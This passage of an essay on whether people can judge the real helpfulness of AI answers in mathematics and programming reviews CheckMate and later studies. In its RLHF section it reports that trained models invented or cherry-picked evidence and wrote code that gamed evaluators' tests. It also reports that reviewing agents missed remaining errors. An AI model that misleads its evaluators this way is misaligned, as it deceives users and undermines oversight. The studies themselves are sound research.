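One error changes r a lot when there are only four responses, but a handful would barely change it among 261 interactions. So the few printed cases are no reason to think that the true relationship is weak, though nobody knows how many more there were.

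Collins and colleagues acknowledge that participants who did not already know how to solve a problem "may be falsely judging the correctness" of a response. They propose running CheckMate with students who have not solved such problems before, and sending the conversations to outside evaluators. These students would not have to imagine what would help a beginner, but they would probably miss more mistakes, so the outside evaluators would be even more necessary.

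Tests of AI on research mathematics have since come to use outside graders routinely. In the 2026 First Proof test, for example, an anonymous jury assessed the answers, as Castelvecchi reported in *Nature*. If a proof is written formally, a computer can check each step so that human readers don't have to judge it, as in the AI company Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

### The authors' advice

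Collins and colleagues advise users, including students and people who mark assignments, to pay attention and avoid "lazy checking". They urge particular caution with long algebraic manipulations, where GPT-4 often went wrong. They also recommend using the models to look up definitions, which participants rated highly, though the definition of a Hermitian matrix got full marks despite having one wrong word.

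The researchers ask developers to build models that communicate calibrated uncertainty, meaning that a model should be right about 80 per cent of the time when it expresses 80 per cent confidence. It was not clear when the models they studied were unsure. They concede that reliable confidence estimates are hard to obtain.

They also want models to accept users' corrections. Li's exchange suggests that models should accept only sound ones, because a model that gives in to every objection will also abandon correct answers.

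They also ask for concise answers and for reasons on demand. Shorter proofs would be less tedious to check. Reasons help only if they are true, and the paper adds that explanations must not mislead. When Gowers asked GPT-4 why an integral was 0, it gave a false reason and a false proof.

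## Do later studies find a gap between perceived and real help?

Later studies find a gap between perceived and real help in school mathematics, programming and office software, though none repeats CheckMate. CheckMate recorded how helpful and correct participants thought the responses were, but did not measure whether the responses improved their work compared with working unaided or with a different response. The correlation of 0.83 between the two ratings therefore cannot show whether the responses people found helpful did help them.

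No work that names the MathConverse dataset seems to replicate the study or reanalyze its data, though someone may have used the data without naming it. The closest tests for a gap between perceived and real help use other tasks.

### Plans people prefer and plans that help

The nearest comparison is *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), in which 126 people answered 300 questions, either school-level maths word problems or trivia questions that required several facts. For each question, language models wrote two step-by-step plans that did not give away the answer. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, or marked the two as tied. They then received one of the plans at random and had three minutes to use it.

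Nobody could try both plans, because they would have known the answer by the second attempt. A plan could therefore look good just because able people happened to get it. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that a person answers correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ controls how sharply the chance changes with the gap between θ and β. A plan is more helpful than another for the same question if its β is lower. The researchers also modelled how long people took to answer correctly.

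The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52 per cent of the maths questions and 56 per cent of the trivia questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If half the questions were maths, the margin of error on the 52 per cent is about 8 points either way, so preferences were at best a weak guide to which plan helped more. People also did not know which plan suited them personally, since they were rarely more accurate or faster with the one they had picked.

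One problem asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. Most people preferred the plan that used season totals. In that plan, 345 − 60 − 150 leaves 135 points, which is 45 three-pointers, or 3 per game. The other plan used per-game averages. There, 345 ÷ 15 is 23 points, and 23 − 4 − 10 leaves 9, which is again 3 three-pointers. Everyone who followed the per-game plan got the answer right, but only 30 per cent of those who followed the season-total plan did. The paper's summary of the season-total method omits the division by 3, which may be the step people got wrong.

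In another maths question, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a needless instruction to round the result. A separate correctness scale, like CheckMate's, is worth having for cases like this. But when Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent using the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a valid step badly, which even a perfect correctness score would not have predicted.

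The result mainly casts doubt on fine distinctions in CheckMate's helpfulness ratings, such as whether a response rated 5 would really help more than one rated 4. It casts less doubt on the ratings as a whole, because the two studies asked for different judgments. Balepur's participants judged plans before using them, and the two plans they compared were often both sound. CheckMate's participants rated responses after a conversation, and those responses ranged from nonsense to complete proofs. It is easier to tell nonsense from a proof than to rank two reasonable plans.

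Correcting for skill also requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Balepur and colleagues identified users by number instead of name. CheckMate could have given each volunteer a random code to reuse on later visits, which would have shown whether anyone had made two entries while protecting their privacy.

### Programming with and without an assistant

Programmers' opinions of an assistant can also differ from its effect on their work. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models through autocomplete or a chat window. As in CheckMate, a model received the task only if the participant typed it in. Unlike CheckMate, the study had a group without AI and ran hidden tests on the finished work.

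The unaided group averaged 400 seconds per task. The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of each model:

| Model | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.19 | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.09 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 6.9 | Not applicable | 60 seconds shorter |

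Programmers rated CodeLlama-34b lowest and GPT-4o highest, yet the two models saved them about the same amount of time. CodeLlama-34b's chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller CodeLlama or GPT-3.5, and several users complained. Slow loading also annoyed CheckMate's volunteers and could have lowered their helpfulness ratings.

The paper's abstract states that preferences do not correlate with performance, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from four models. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no group finished significantly more tasks than the unaided one. The researchers tested GPT-4o later, so they did not randomly assign people to it alongside the other models. Their more cautious wording, that preferences do not necessarily match performance, fits the evidence better.

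Comparison with the unaided group also showed differences in speed that ratings could not have shown. On algorithmic problems, the tasks closest to mathematics, programmers with AI took 11.4 per cent longer than those without it. They were 26.3 per cent faster on tasks that involved rearranging data.

### Software help that seemed accurate

People who cannot do a task themselves may not realise that an assistant's instructions for it are wrong. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, asked 16 people to complete PowerPoint and Excel tasks with two assistants based on GPT-4. One was plain ChatGPT. The other, SoftAIBot, could also consult the software's manual and suggested better ways to phrase questions. The researchers graded the assistants' instructions against a correct sequence of steps, external grading of a kind CheckMate lacked.

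| PowerPoint tasks | Plain ChatGPT | SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the instructions, graded by the researchers | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Participants who thought the help accurate | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Average share of the task completed | 35% | 45% |
| Participants who finished | 0 | 0 |

One participant wanted a shape to move in a zigzag, and ChatGPT directed them to a "zigzag" menu option that does not exist. The participant could not understand why it was up to them to find it. Ten of the 16 participants had similar trouble matching false instructions to the real menus.

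Khurana and colleagues conclude that users could not recognise the difference in accuracy between the assistants. But with 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between 8 and 12. Participants also trusted SoftAIBot significantly more for PowerPoint (14 of 16, against 4 of 16), so they had noticed some difference between the assistants. This is a good reason to ask about accuracy, trust and ease of use separately.

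The study shows that someone can think an assistant's help is accurate and still be unable to do the job. CheckMate's participants could have had the same experience, but they did not have to submit a finished proof. The later study does not show that the assistants failed to help, because it had no unaided group and people might have completed even less without them.

### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

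If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could teach a model to produce more such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing small models before and after RLHF.

The model had two tasks, which were to answer questions about a long passage and argue for its answers, and to write programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with bonuses for correct judgments. Readers had 3 minutes per answer, and students had 10 minutes per program. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and the researchers knew the correct answers.

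| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Rise in evaluators' error rate | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 7.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 15.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Programming, trained to pass two simple tests | 14.3 points | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

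Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the reading models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its code passed the tests evaluators tended to try but failed on other inputs.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval because the training signal came from two automatic tests. Wen and colleagues chose these to imitate evaluators, who typically tried two or three simple tests. Evaluators' verdicts correlated more closely with each other (r = 0.63) than with whether the program was correct (r = 0.49), so adding a second rater with the same habits would not have solved the problem. A study like CheckMate needs graders with more time or better methods than its participants.

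These results support Albert Jiang's suggestion that chat models' natural-sounding language fools people, but they do not confirm it for CheckMate. The evaluators had limited time and could not ask follow-up questions, the tasks were not mathematical, and the models were much smaller than GPT-4. CheckMate also did not compare any model before and after RLHF.

Balepur and colleagues later examined one part of this process, the reward models that developers use to imitate human judgements during training. On trivia, all six reward models they tested agreed more often with people's preferences than with what helped them. On maths, two agreed more with preferences, two more with what helped, and two equally with both. The paper's general claim that reward models favour preferred plans over helpful ones therefore rests largely on the trivia results.

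### Measured benefit in mathematics

Katie Collins, who led the CheckMate study, has since helped to measure whether AI improves people's mathematical work. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to translate six theorems and their proofs from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The participants translated three without AI in one week and three with any AI tools they liked in another, in random order. The researchers matched the two sets for difficulty, and experienced Lean users graded the results.

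AI raised the probability of a correct translation by 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 50. It had no significant effect on time. Participants took an estimated 7 minutes or so longer with AI, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. The team knew which participant had done each problem, so its analysis allowed for differences between participants and between problems.

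This benefit was measured, but in only seven people, between May and August 2025. The task was narrower than CheckMate's because participants already had the proof. One person with limited experience let AI do most of the work and got only one problem right with it. The team did not compare the gains with ratings of helpfulness, so the study cannot show whether people knew which tools were helping them.

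Surveys of students can record perceived help without measuring real help. *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses*, a pilot by Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas (2025), found that 11 of 19 responses were in favor of Microsoft Copilot in the course, but it did not measure learning. One student valued Copilot's mistakes because they made the student think through the problem. CheckMate's question about solving the problem could easily miss this benefit.

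A wrong proof from Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system in which several AI agents work on a research problem, helped a mathematician answer an open question. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marc Lackenby used the system on a question about finite groups. A group can be described by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof, and one of its reviewing agents found a flaw in it. Lackenby admired the strategy, saw how to fill the gap and proved that every finite group does have such a description.

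A CheckMate participant might have rated that draft low for correctness but high for helpfulness. This case also ended in a finished proof, although nobody knows how long Lackenby would have taken without the system. He thought it worked best for people who knew the area. Other users found it less effective, and Zheng and colleagues report selected cases without comparing them to work done without the system.

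They also describe two ways the system can mislead people. Mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with rigour, but language models can typeset a bad proof well. And when an agent cannot repair an argument, repeated review sometimes leads it to a version whose remaining errors the AI reviewers no longer detect. This is rare, but it resembles what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators. It suggests that AI reviewers would not be a safe substitute for external graders.

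### What a proof checker can settle

With a proof checker such as Lean, software rather than the rater checks each step, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the check. Lean would have caught the dropped 1 in GPT-4's proof about 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ.

Proof checkers can now handle very large proofs written by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995, so the advance was in checking the proof by computer. AI has also produced new mathematics, including recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic contrasts with this project.

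Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its version of Fermat's theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. In CheckMate, a checker would have exposed both misprinted theorems, because they were false and so had no valid proof. But it would not catch a misprint that made a theorem weaker. If someone typed 2 for √5 in Hurwitz's theorem, the bound on the error would be looser and the statement would still be true. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the proof would not establish Hurwitz's theorem.

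Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real students in *LeanSide*. LeanSide uses language models to translate each step of a student's proof into Lean, tries to prove it, and reports the result in ordinary language. The researchers analysed 23 sessions with students on a university linear algebra course and encouraged them to choose problems they were unsure how to solve. Unlike some CheckMate participants, these students did not have to imagine a beginner's needs.

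Experts reviewed the same steps and feedback as the students. Of 117 incorrect steps, LeanSide translated 22 into something the student had not meant, often because it silently corrected a small mistake. Students usually noticed, agreeing with the experts on 83 per cent of the unfaithful translations. The three they missed all led to unproductive revisions. Typically LeanSide had proved its altered version and marked the step green, so the student looked elsewhere for the error. Another student discovered that Lean had verified a step only because both sides came to 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

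Students also agreed with the experts on 91 per cent of the accurate feedback and 99 per cent of the inaccurate feedback. This is much more encouraging than CheckMate's examples of missed errors, but the task was easier in one respect. Students judged feedback on single steps of their own proofs, and the researchers asked them each time whether it was right. One student said that judging one step was much easier than judging a whole proof. Studies that ask for a single correctness rating for a long response could also ask about each step.

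Accurate feedback did not always help. Experts found that only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps explained the mistake in the way a human collaborator would. Lean's errors often concerned a detail far below the level at which the student was thinking. Of 87 revisions, 52 made progress, while in 25 the student got stuck, went off course or did not find the feedback useful. Guo and colleagues had no group working without LeanSide, so they could not measure how much the system contributed to the 52 successful revisions.

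The usefulness of a correct proof also depends on what the reader wants from it. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, told Anthropic that such techniques would find errors in the literature and reduce referees' work. But he also thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the finished proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.
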